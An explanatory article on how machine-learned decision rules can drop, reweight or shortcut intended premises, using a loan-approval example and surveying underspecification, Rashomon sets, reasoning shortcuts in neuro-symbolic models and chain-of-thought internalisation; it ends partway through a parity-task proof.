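# How learned decision rules drop or reweight premises, and why it is hard to see

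## What it means for a learned rule to lose a premise

Machine learning builds programs from examples. Developers collect cases with known answers, such as old loan files marked with the lender's decision, and run a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose program until its outputs match those answers. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and employers use these programs to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Each program has a decision rule, in the broad sense of whatever it does to get from its inputs to a decision, but nobody wrote that rule and often nobody can write it down.

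Developers usually have a view about what a decision should rest on. A premise is a fact or condition that the decision is supposed to depend on, and an intermediate step is a conclusion on the way from the premises to the decision. Training can produce a rule that departs from the intended premises or intermediate steps without changing the share of cases the program gets right. Anyone who relies on accuracy figures can therefore miss the departure, and so can the people about whom the system decides.

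### A loan rule and three changes to it

A lender's rule for small loans, written by hand, might run like this:

1. Add up the payslips to get monthly income.
2. Subtract the rent to get the money left over each month.
3. If the money left over reaches a set threshold, approve the loan. Otherwise refuse it.

When a loan officer assesses an applicant, the payslips and the rent are premises, and income and money left over are intermediate steps. The officer can check each one against the documents, and a refused applicant can ask which one led to the refusal.

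Suppose someone deletes the rent, so that step 2 passes income through unchanged. The rule has dropped a premise, because its decision no longer depends on rent at all. Most applicants would notice nothing, because they would get the same answer under either rule. But people with decent pay and very high rent would now get loans they can't afford.

Or suppose the rule still includes rent but counts it at half its value. This reweights the premise, which is harder to catch than dropping it. An auditor who keeps raising the rent in a test file will still see the approval turn into a refusal at some point, but this shows only that rent matters. The auditor would also have to measure how much it matters and compare that with the intended weight. In the hand-written rule, a pound of rent cancels a pound of income, but for many real decisions nobody ever fixed the intended weights. In those cases,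 "reweighting" has a clear meaning only relative to some earlier version of the rule.

The third change replaces the whole chain with a direct link from postcode to approval. This is a shortcut, a route to the answer that skips intended premises or steps and works on the training data. It works on the lender's old files because most people in some postcodes had enough money left over and most people in others didn't. Two neighbours get the same answer even if one earns twice as much as the other. Moving to a different postcode might get a refused applicant approved, but a pay rise would not.

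A rule can skip a step without losing a premise. The lender could look up every decision in a table with a row for each payslip total and a column for each rent. Nobody would calculate the money left over, but every decision would still depend on payslips and rent exactly as before.

### How training produces a rule that nobody wrote

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. A very small one for the loan decision could be

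score = a × income + b × rent + c × postcode + d

where "postcode" is 1 for certain districts and 0 for the rest, and a positive score means approval. Training starts from arbitrary values of a, b, c and d. The training program runs the formula on the old files, compares the outputs with the recorded answers, and computes a loss: a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the answers and small when they are close. Then comes gradient descent. For each parameter, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and moves the parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each parameter θ becomes θ − η·∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. For a large model this happens a great many times, on small batches of files.

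The loss depends only on the outputs. Nothing in it measures the route. If postcode and money left over point the same way on every file in the training data, a model that uses one and a model that uses the other can reach exactly the same loss, and gradient descent has no reason to prefer the one the lender had in mind. (Developers can add terms to the loss that grade intermediate steps. That requires someone to label the steps, and ordinary training doesn't include it.)

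In the four-parameter formula, a lost premise would be easy to spot because b would be close to zero. It is harder to spot in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, applies a fixed bend or threshold to it, and passes the result on. The rent goes in as one number, but the first layer multiplies it by hundreds or thousands of different weights and the next layer mixes the products with everything else in the file, so no single parameter is "the rent parameter". The first layer can have sizeable weights on rent while later layers cancel its effect, either entirely or only for certain combinations of the other inputs. Someone who holds the model can print every parameter and every multiplication, but she won't find a line that reads "income minus rent".

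Earlier learning programs worked on written rules, and in the early 1980s the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski catalogued the operations they used to generalise from examples. One of these, which he called "dropping condition", deletes a condition from a rule's if-part. "If income is high and rent is low, approve" becomes "if income is high, approve", and anyone who compares the two rules can see which premise was dropped. Michalski (1993) wrote in *Inferential Theory of Learning as a Conceptual Basis for Multistrategy Learning* that symbolic systems usually generalise in explicit and comprehensible steps, whereas a neural network can get the same overall effect through a long series of small changes to its weights, each of which may be hard to explain as a rule of inference.

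In Soar, a problem-solving program from the same period, researchers could tell which premise a learned rule had lost, why it was lost and how risky the loss was, which nobody can do for a large neural network just by reading its weights. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) explains that when Soar finished a subgoal, it created a new rule, a "chunk", that led directly from the starting situation to the result, so that it could skip the intermediate work next time. The chunk's conditions were the facts that existed beforehand and that the problem solving had examined, so it dropped the intermediate steps but kept the premises in use, much as in the lender's table. A later tidying stage removed conditions that hardly narrowed the matches, and this could remove a premise too. In a sliding-tile puzzle on a three-by-three board, the tidying deleted tests on some neighbouring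 cells. Those tests had jointly implied that the blank was moving to the centre, the only cell with four neighbours, and the tidied chunk no longer required this. Laird and colleagues judged that the tidying slightly raised the chance of an over-general rule, but this had never caused trouble in practice.

### When the loss happens

A premise can disappear during training. Because the lender's old files come from years when postcode tracked money left over, the model uses postcode as a shortcut from its first day in use. There is no earlier version to compare it with, so it can only be judged against what the lender intended.

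It can also disappear at an update. Developers retrain models because the world changes and stops matching the training data, a problem known as dataset shift. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a hospital whose district gentrifies, so that its patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The same change would make a lender's postcode link less reliable, and retraining on new files might remove the link or replace it with a different one. Hatherley also imagines a doctor who enters three findings into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same findings for a second patient, whose history matches in every relevant respect, and gets a different diagnosis. Two hospitals could also get different diagnoses for matching patients if they update their copies of the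 system separately on local data. An update can improve a model overall but make it worse on particular cases, so the newer output isn't necessarily better. If the model is updated continuously with new data, as some researchers propose, there may be no distinct old and new versions to compare.

Finally, a premise that a model uses on average can drop out within a single run, while the parameters stay fixed. The model's decisions might depend on rent for most applicants but not for this one, because another feature of her file matters so much that her rent doesn't change the decision. Or the lender might use a language model that writes out the subtraction of rent from income and then produces an answer that would have been the same without it.

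Even under the lender's own rule, a premise can make no difference to a decision. An applicant whose income is below the threshold is refused whatever her rent, and that is the rule working as intended. So a premise that made no difference in a run has gone missing only if the intended rule would have let it make a difference there.

### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of opacity that make it hard to see when a learned rule has lost a premise. Hatherley takes the definitions from Anders Søgaard. A model has inference-opacity when experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training-opacity when they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. On this account, inference-opacity comes from size, because a person cannot hold millions of parameters in mind. Training-opacity arises because the learning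 process is sensitive to small differences in the data, even the order of the examples.

For the loan model, inference-opacity means that the lender can't see whether rent matters now, and training-opacity means that it can't see which old files produced the postcode link. A model can be inference-opaque without being training-opaque. Suppose a decision tree (a set of nested if-then questions) has a hundred thousand branches, each set by a simple count over the old files. It is easy to establish where any branch came from, but nobody could follow the whole tree. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes much the same distinction between "prediction opacity" and "learning opacity", and points out that the sources of learning opacity still lack a thorough conceptual analysis.

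Update opacity is Hatherley's own addition. It arises when users cannot tell how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. He treats it as a subtype of inference-opacity with time added: the thing to explain is the difference between two versions. This has a practical consequence. A tool that explains the current model's output, even a perfect one, says nothing by itself about what the previous model did with the same input. (Hatherley's candidate remedies, such as a report to users with each update, have limits that he sets out himself.)

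His formal definition is narrower than that summary, covering only cases in which the old and new versions give different outputs for the same input. The broader wording is more useful for lost premises, because an update could replace income-minus-rent with postcode without changing the output on any file the loan officer has seen, so she would have no discrepancy to notice.

Hatherley sometimes writes of updates being opaque to users and sometimes to experts. *Update Opacity* (2026) focuses on users in their setting. On its account, an update is not opaque if the person relying on the system understands enough about the change to identify its basis, communicate it and act on it, even without a full account of the mechanism. The same update can therefore be opaque to a loan officer and clear enough to the engineer who made it.

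One objection is that human experts do this too. Doctors change their advice, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing the reason. Hatherley replies that one can ask a human expert why today's answer differs from last year's. That reply depends on the expert's account being correct, and people do misreport their own reasons. His stronger point seems to be that a single update can alter millions of decisions at once, whereas one expert advises a limited number of people.

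All of these differ from two more familiar obstacles, secrecy and technical illiteracy. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms themselves. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) draws a related distinction between "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, and "standard" opacity, which comes from how the system processes data. The lender could end the secrecy by publishing its model, and a course in statistics would deal with the illiteracy, but an applicant would still face the printout of parameters. The lender would face the same printout, and may not know the model's rule either.

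### When dropping a premise is right

Some premises should be dropped. Suppose the lender asks how long the applicant has had her current phone number because somebody once thought this important, but the answer has no bearing on whether she can afford the loan. A model whose output does not depend on the answer is a better rule than the one the lender wrote.

*The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) provides evidence that this happens in practice. It reports results on patient data from an oncology institute in Ljubljana for three tasks: diagnosis from lymphography, prognosis of breast cancer recurrence, and location of a primary tumour. One of the programs, ASSISTANT, built decision trees and then pruned them. Pruning removes conditions joined by "and", which is similar to deleting the rent. On all three tasks the pruned trees were smaller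 and more accurate than the unpruned ones. There were only a few hundred noisy records to learn from, so some conditions had presumably fitted accidents of the sample.

The same paper also reports that the breast cancer rules of AQ15, the paper's main program, shrank from 160 elementary conditions to 7 while accuracy rose from 66% to 68%. This result is easy to misapply because the cut removed whole alternatives joined by "or". It is mainly evidence that many routes to a diagnosis were redundant, and weaker evidence about premises.

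The pruning result is also limited because all the patients came from one institute. The gain in accuracy shows only that the deleted conditions weren't needed for patients like those. A shortcut could pass the same test. If the lender trains a model that ignores rent and uses postcode, then tests it on old files it had set aside, accuracy may hold steady or even rise, as it did for the pruned trees.

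To tell the two cases apart, the lender needs files in which rent and postcode support different decisions, and its archive may contain hardly any. It also needs to decide what the loan ought to depend on, which no number of files can settle. A lender that has promised to judge each applicant by what she can afford loses a premise when it switches to postcodes, even if postcodes predict repayment slightly better.

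## Mathematical results on why right answers leave the reasoning open

A model with two weights is enough to work out the lender's postcode problem exactly. Let x₁ be 1 for applicants with sufficient income and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that the correct decision simply equals x₁. The lender also stores a postcode code, x₂. In its old files, everyone with sufficient income lives in a district with code 3 and everyone else lives in a district with code 0, so x₂ is 3 times x₁ on every file. The model computes

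score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more.

### One equation with two unknowns

On the old files, the score is (w₁ + 3w₂)x₁, which always matches the correct decision if w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. This one equation has two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. They include the intended rule (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) and a rule that ignores income (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1/3). Both rules have zero squared error. Because the loss depends only on outputs, adding any number of files with the same pattern would give the lender no grounds for choosing between them.

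If both weights start at zero, gradient descent reaches one particular solution. Because x₂ is always three times x₁, the error is three times as sensitive to w₂ as to w₁, and each step moves w₂ three times as far. The weights therefore always have the form (t, 3t). They stop changing when t + 9t = 1, which gives w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3.

An applicant from the old files with sufficient income scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, which is correct, but 90% of that score comes from postcode. A new applicant who has sufficient income and lives in the other district (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0) scores 0.1, and the lender refuses her. Someone with insufficient income in the favoured district scores 0.9 and gets a loan. At a threshold of 0.5, no applicant's income ever changes the decision, so the rule has in effect dropped income, although it may look as if training has only reweighted it because it still affects the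 score.

The 90% depends on the number 3, which is only a code. If the lender had used 1 for the favoured district, the same procedure would have given weights of 0.5 and 0.5. With a code of 10, postcode would have supplied about 99% of the score. The clerk who picked the code in effect decided how much postcode would matter, and had no reason to suspect it.

In this example the right file would fix the problem. One applicant with sufficient income from the other district, correctly marked as an approval, adds the equation w₁ = 1, which forces w₂ to zero. (If such files are rare, the correction is slow, because each one contributes very little to the average error.)

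### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, study the same problem in large models and also compare it to a system of equations with too many unknowns. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is set aside for testing. If the pipeline selects only for that kind of performance, it returns an arbitrary one of these models, so developers may not get one with the intended structure even if the group includes one.

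Their experiments changed only something that should not matter, such as the random seed (the number that determines a network's random starting weights). They then ran stress tests on the resulting models. Each test probed one particular behaviour, for example by comparing performance across groups of people, using data from a different source, or altering one feature of an input to see whether the output changed. The experiments covered deep learning pipelines of the kind used in real products for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In all four areas, models with equivalent held-out performance behaved differently under stress. Pipelines that differed only in their seed could even produce models with different shortcuts.

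D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the shortcut predicts better than the intended rule. Their example of the familiar failure is a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, and that judgement may have used information that wasn't in the photograph. The most accurate model for those photographs therefore has to use the ink, and retraining with a new seed will produce another model that uses it. With underspecification, the intended rule is as accurate as the shortcut, and different runs can learn different rules.

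A simple check, then, is to train several models and see whether they behave alike. If they disagree under stress tests, that is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement is much weaker evidence against it. The loan model starts from zero weights every time, so every run ends with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and the lender would see the models agree perfectly even though they had all learned the wrong rule.

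### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019), he was warning that if several models fit the data equally well and each implies a different explanation of how the data arose, a good fit doesn't show which explanation is correct.

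Researchers now call the group of near-equal models the Rashomon set. The definition in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) starts from a reference model f₀ that performs satisfactorily and a tolerance ε. The set contains every model f, within some chosen class of models, that satisfies

err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε

where err is the error rate on test data. Such a set can be very large. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) used one with roughly 2 million models as a benchmark. Developers may not need to examine all of them, since small sets gave a close estimate of how many people would get conflicting predictions. This worked only when the small sets reflected every important source of variation, including differences in the training data.

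Marx and colleagues say that a problem has predictive multiplicity when almost equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same person. They measure it in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would reverse. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developers swapped their model for a single competitor. In data on criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions of 44%.

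Accurate models can disagree only so much. When two yes-or-no models conflict about someone, exactly one is wrong, so the number of people they conflict about can't exceed their combined number of errors. If the best model has error rate R, discrepancy is therefore at most 2R + ε. Marx and colleagues give an artificial problem that reaches this limit, with 100 cases and four models, each wrong about a different 25. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, and no case gets the same answer from all four.

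Reoffending is hard to predict, so R is large and models' predictions can conflict in many cases. By contrast, the loan models make no errors on the old files, so they have no predictive multiplicity there, even though one uses income and another uses postcode. The 44% figure shows that many people's predictions depended on an arbitrary choice of model, but it doesn't show that any model had dropped a premise. Two models could use the same inputs with slightly different weights and still disagree about borderline cases.

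Two models can also make identical yes-or-no predictions but estimate very different risks. In one such example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), one model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A judge or loan officer would react very differently to those two figures. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier work on risk scores found that predictions vary most near the decision boundary and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

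The idea closest to a lost premise is "decision-basis multiplicity", which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines as comparable models reaching the same decision about the same input using different features. The paper looks for this by comparing attribution scores, the numbers a tool assigns to inputs to represent their share in a decision. It adds that low agreement between the scores does not prove that the models work differently inside.

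### Right rule, wrong concepts

One response is to build a neuro-symbolic system, in which developers write a logical rule by hand and train a neural network only to recognise the facts the rule needs. The network, called the concept extractor, turns a raw input such as a photograph into concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light". The rule, called the inference layer, turns those concepts into a decision. Labelling every concept in every photograph is expensive, so developers usually train the system on the final decisions alone.

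The rule is then correct and anyone can read it, but the concepts may not mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, survey this problem, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut: the model gives accurate answers that comply with the rule while misidentifying the concepts in it. To state this formally, let g be the list of true concepts in a scene, α(g) the list that the extractor produces, and β the rule. The extractor has taken a reasoning shortcut if

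β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, although α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible g.

Their main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Suppose the extractor swaps the two concepts:

| What is on the road | Correct decision | Extractor's output | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Go | Neither | Go |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only | Stop |
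| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only | Stop |
| Both | Stop | Both | Stop |

Every decision is correct, and the table lists every possible combination, so collecting more photographs won't expose the swap. This differs from the loan model, where one unusual file would have been enough to expose the problem because the old files lacked a combination that mattered. Here the problem comes from a rule that treats the two concepts identically.

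The car still stops for pedestrians and for red lights, so it hasn't dropped a premise either. The error is in the intermediate step, and it becomes visible when someone uses that step for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the same extractor into an ambulance whose rule allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road. The car's explanations would also be wrong, since a passenger who asked why it stopped for a pedestrian would be told that there was a red light. A formal proof that the system "always stops for pedestrians" would apply only to whatever the extractor labels "pedestrian".

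### Counting the wrong readings

Because the rule is explicit, researchers can count the wrong readings it allows. They count every way of translating true concepts into extracted ones that gives the right decision on all the training data, then subtract one for the correct translation.

The driving rule has few enough translations to count by hand. "Neither" has to stay "neither", since nothing else leads to "go". Each of the other three situations can become any of the three that lead to "stop", which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 translations, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the training data never shows a pedestrian and a red light together, that situation can become any of the four, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 translations and 35 shortcuts, nine more than with complete data.

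If M combinations of concepts lead to the same decision, they multiply the number of translations by M to the power M. The count therefore grows very quickly when a rule sorts many situations into a few decisions, as rules about people tend to do.

These counts cover what training could produce, but they don't measure how likely it is to do so. A network might find the intended concepts anyway. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, although the literature contains many cases from standard benchmarks.

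### When the system learns the rule too

In many systems the network is not given the rule and has to learn the inference layer together with the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. A "joint" reasoning shortcut can involve wrong concepts, a wrong rule, or a wrong rule that compensates for wrong concepts.

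In their test task, a model receives images of two handwritten digits and must classify the sum as odd or even. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. Many of the shortcuts in the larger count differ only in what the learned rule would do with concepts that the extractor never produces, and counting those variants once reduces the total to about 127. The gap widens for larger ranges. In the largest case they report, there are about 260,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million with a learned one, after removing the duplicates.

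Their experiments suggest that models do take these shortcuts. They score both answers and concepts with F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. On the odd-or-even task, all six types of model scored at least 0.90 for answers, but none reached 0.50 for concepts. One of the six, which had the correct rule from the start, scored 0.99 for answers and 0.43 for concepts. As the theory predicted, the same model did much better on concepts, scoring 0.99, in plain addition of two digits, which provably has no such shortcuts.

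In another experiment, the training data included pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one, but never the reverse order. A model can get every training pair right by reducing each digit to 1 for odd or 0 for even and subtracting the second from the first. For these pairs, the result is 1 when the sum is odd and 0 when it is even. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the subtraction gives −1, so the shortcut fails. A model trained only on the answers scored 0.99 on pairs in the familiar order and 0.01 on pairs in the reverse order. Labels for all the concepts raised the reverse-order score to 0.40. Only concept labels combined with direct training on the rule raised it to 0.97.

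### Conditions that rule shortcuts out

Shortcuts disappear if each decision can come from only one combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs 2C₁ + C₂ for two yes-or-no concepts. The four combinations produce 0, 1, 2 and 3, so if the data covers all four, a model that gets every answer right must also have the concepts right. Few practical rules work this way, because most decisions have far fewer possible outcomes than there are situations.

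Developers can also limit what the extractor is able to learn. Take the "exclusive or" of two bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. An extractor that reads both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it has to read each bit separately and in the same way, only one remains, reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Addition rules out that shortcut too, because two zeros and two ones have different sums. More generally, if an extractor reads each item separately and the rule gives a different answer for every repeated value (two zeros, two ones, two twos and so on), then driving the error on answers towards zero is guaranteed to drive the error on concepts towards zero.

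More varied data helps when the rule gives different results for right and wrong readings. Suppose a system learns digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the 5 and therefore the 4, and adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes the 3 and therefore the 2. Training on a second task with the same concepts can also rule out wrong readings. The original two sums allow 60 readings of the four digits. If the system must also give the products, four remain. One is correct, and the other three swap 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both pairs. Neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits, so more examples of these two pairs would not remove the swaps.

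Bortolotti and colleagues prove a more general result for learned rules. If the count of joint shortcuts is zero, every model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts and rule, apart from harmless relabelling. The theorem assumes that the input unambiguously determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It also assumes that the inference layer's predictions don't improve when probability is spread across concepts that lead to different answers.

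Even with all of these results, developers still need to check whether their own rule is safe. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this check as a puzzle and ask whether it has exactly one solution. In one of their examples, four images show the digits 0 to 3, once each. The first and fourth must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints. Revealing the first digit leaves two of them, and also revealing the second leaves only one.

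One natural way to test a rule for shortcuts is to swap two digits in a valid solution. If the solution stays valid, there is a shortcut, but a rule can have one even if every swap makes the solution invalid. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the image before, with 0 following 2. Any swap breaks the rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 are as valid as 0, 1, 2.

Takemura and colleagues built a program that searches for every alternative solution and, if it finds any, adds constraints until only the intended one is left. They also show that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. This means roughly that a shortcut is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly establish for every set of rules that none exists. Their program also needs explicit constraints and a person who can say what each concept should be. An ordinary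 neural network has no named concepts or written constraints, so a lender using one could not apply the program to it.

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) had the model classify each new input by its similarity to labelled examples. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for concepts rose from 4% to 96% on an odd-or-even digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric patterns. The method relies on inputs that share a concept forming a recognisable cluster, which is easier for digits than for street scenes. It also improved the concepts on a real driving dataset, but Marconato and colleagues list both it and ordinary concept labelling as failing to prevent all shortcuts there.

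### Whether to look for a readable model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist known for her work on interpretable models, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the Rashomon set. If many models are about equally accurate, some may be simple enough for a person to read, and developers can choose one of those with little or no loss of accuracy. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) summarises the position of Rudin and her colleagues as using multiplicity to find simpler models "without sacrificing accuracy".

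The loan model supports her. The line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 contains the rule "approve if income is sufficient", which is short, readable and perfectly accurate on the old files. It also contains "approve if the postcode code is 3", which is just as short, readable and accurate. So choosing a readable model doesn't guarantee the right premises, but it lets the lender see which premises the model uses. A loan officer who read the postcode rule would notice that income was missing, which the accuracy figures wouldn't show.

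Her argument holds only if the set contains a readable model with the right premises, and sometimes the set has no such model. In the skin-cancer example, a model that ignores the ink is less accurate on the old photographs than one that uses it. Unless the developers accept a larger drop in accuracy, the model that ignores the ink falls outside the set, and searching the set more thoroughly won't find it.

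Developers also have to find the readable model. Algorithms can explore the whole Rashomon set for sparse decision trees, meaning trees with few questions, and these suit data that already comes as a table of meaningful quantities. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that listing the whole set is generally intractable for most other kinds of model, so developers search it for models with a property they want. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a model picked at random from the set may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one in it, so the search can be worthwhile even if developers never see the full set.

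Rudin's case is therefore strongest for problems like the lender's, where inputs such as income and rent already have clear meanings. It is weaker for photographs, because the system has to learn the concepts before any rule can use them. The models that Bortolotti and colleagues tested applied a readable rule to named concepts, and they still learned the wrong concepts. An auditor of the self-driving car could read the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" and agree with it. To discover that the car's "red light" concept stands for a pedestrian, she would have to show the car a pedestrian on a road with no traffic lights and check which concept it detected.

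## Experiments that follow a model through training and retraining

Counting shortcuts shows which rules training could produce. Researchers find out which ones it does produce by training models on small tasks whose correct rule they already know. Some experiments remove intermediate steps, while others generate examples from a known rule and check whether the model has learned it. Retraining raises a similar question about two versions of a model, but a lender or hospital may have no written rule to compare either version with.

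### Removing the written steps

Language models often answer hard questions more accurately if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). This is slow because the model writes one token (a word, part of a word or symbol) at a time. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) tried to keep the accuracy without having the model write out its reasoning. Their method, stepwise internalisation, starts with a model that writes every step, then gradually deletes the steps from its training examples.

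Take 12 × 34. Long multiplication splits it into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. Deng and colleagues wrote every number backwards, which makes the steps easier for the model to predict, so the full example reads 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4. Training then goes through these stages:

| Stage | Steps the model must write | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
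| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the working and y is the answer, then the loss after s deletions is

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x)

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the remaining steps and the answer. By the last stage only −log P(y | x) is left. A model trained without any working has exactly this loss from the beginning, so the two methods end up with the same goal and differ in the parameters they start from.

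That difference matters a great deal. These are the accuracies for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters:

| Digits in each number | All steps written | Trained without steps | Steps gradually removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

For nine-digit numbers, the full working took 246 tokens. The final model wrote none of them and ran about 11 times faster. The method worked less well on school word problems, where a larger model, Mistral 7B, scored 68% with written steps, 51% after internalisation and 38% when trained without steps.

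The training was also fragile. On seven-digit numbers, it failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens in each pass through the data instead of 8. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, but one model could multiply after losing all its written steps and the other couldn't.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their models lose interpretable intermediate steps. A reader of the original model's output could check 48 and 360 before accepting 408, but the final model outputs only 408.

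### Whether the steps survive inside

High accuracy doesn't show whether the model still works out the partial products internally or gets the answer another way. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a model's internals to find out. They trained two very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on four-digit multiplication. One was trained by gradually removing steps, and it got every product right. The other was trained on answers alone and got fewer than 1% of products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct.

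In 12 × 34, the units digit comes from 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit needs 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4. In general, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two numbers aᵢ and bⱼ. The running sum for digit k of the answer is

ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1

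The digit is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the carry is the number of whole tens. A digit in the middle of a long product therefore depends on many input digits, and the running sum is a natural intermediate step to look for.

Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how the model's scores for each output digit moved. In the model trained with steps, the scores depended on the input digits as the arithmetic requires. In the other model, the scores for the middle output digits did not depend correctly on earlier input digits, so the model had in effect dropped some of its premises for those outputs. They then used a simple linear formula, known as a probe, to estimate the running sum from each model's internal values. The errors were much smaller for the model trained with steps.

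They also traced that model's attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information between positions in the text. Parts of the first layer each read a pair of digits and stored information about their product. The second layer then collected the relevant products. The model had stopped writing the steps but still carried out something very similar, with no sign of a lost premise. This is good evidence about a two-layer model doing multiplication, but it doesn't show what happened inside the models that Deng and colleagues trained on word problems, where accuracy fell.

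### A proof for the parity task

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that internalisation works for an idealised transformer on the parity task. The model receives n inputs, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a secret set of k of them. Flipping any one of the k flips the answer, so each is a premise that the model must not drop or underweight. Knowing 15 of 16 relevant inputs gives no information about the answer, which makes parity very hard to learn from answers alone. Gradient-based methods with a feasible number of examples and updates can do almost no better than guessing, according to an earlier theorem that Huang and colleagues use.

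Written steps make the task manageable by splitting it into pairs. If k is 16, the working first gives the products of 8 pairs, then combines these into 4 products, then 2, then the answer. The model has one layer for each of these four levels, and training goes as follows:

1. The examples show every product, and the first layer learns which inputs to combine into the 8 pairs.
2. Training blanks out those 8 products, so the second layer has to build the next 4 from the first layer's internal results.
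3. Training blanks out those 4 as well, and the third layer learns to produce the next 2.
4. Training blanks out the last 2, and the fourth layer learns to produce the answer.

Each stage removes a whole level, and each level has half as many products as the one before. With k relevant inputs, there are therefore log₂ k stages, the number of times k can be halved to reach 1. That is 4 stages for 16 inputs and 10 for 1,024. Removing one product at a time would take k − 1 stages, or 1,023 for 1,024 inputs.

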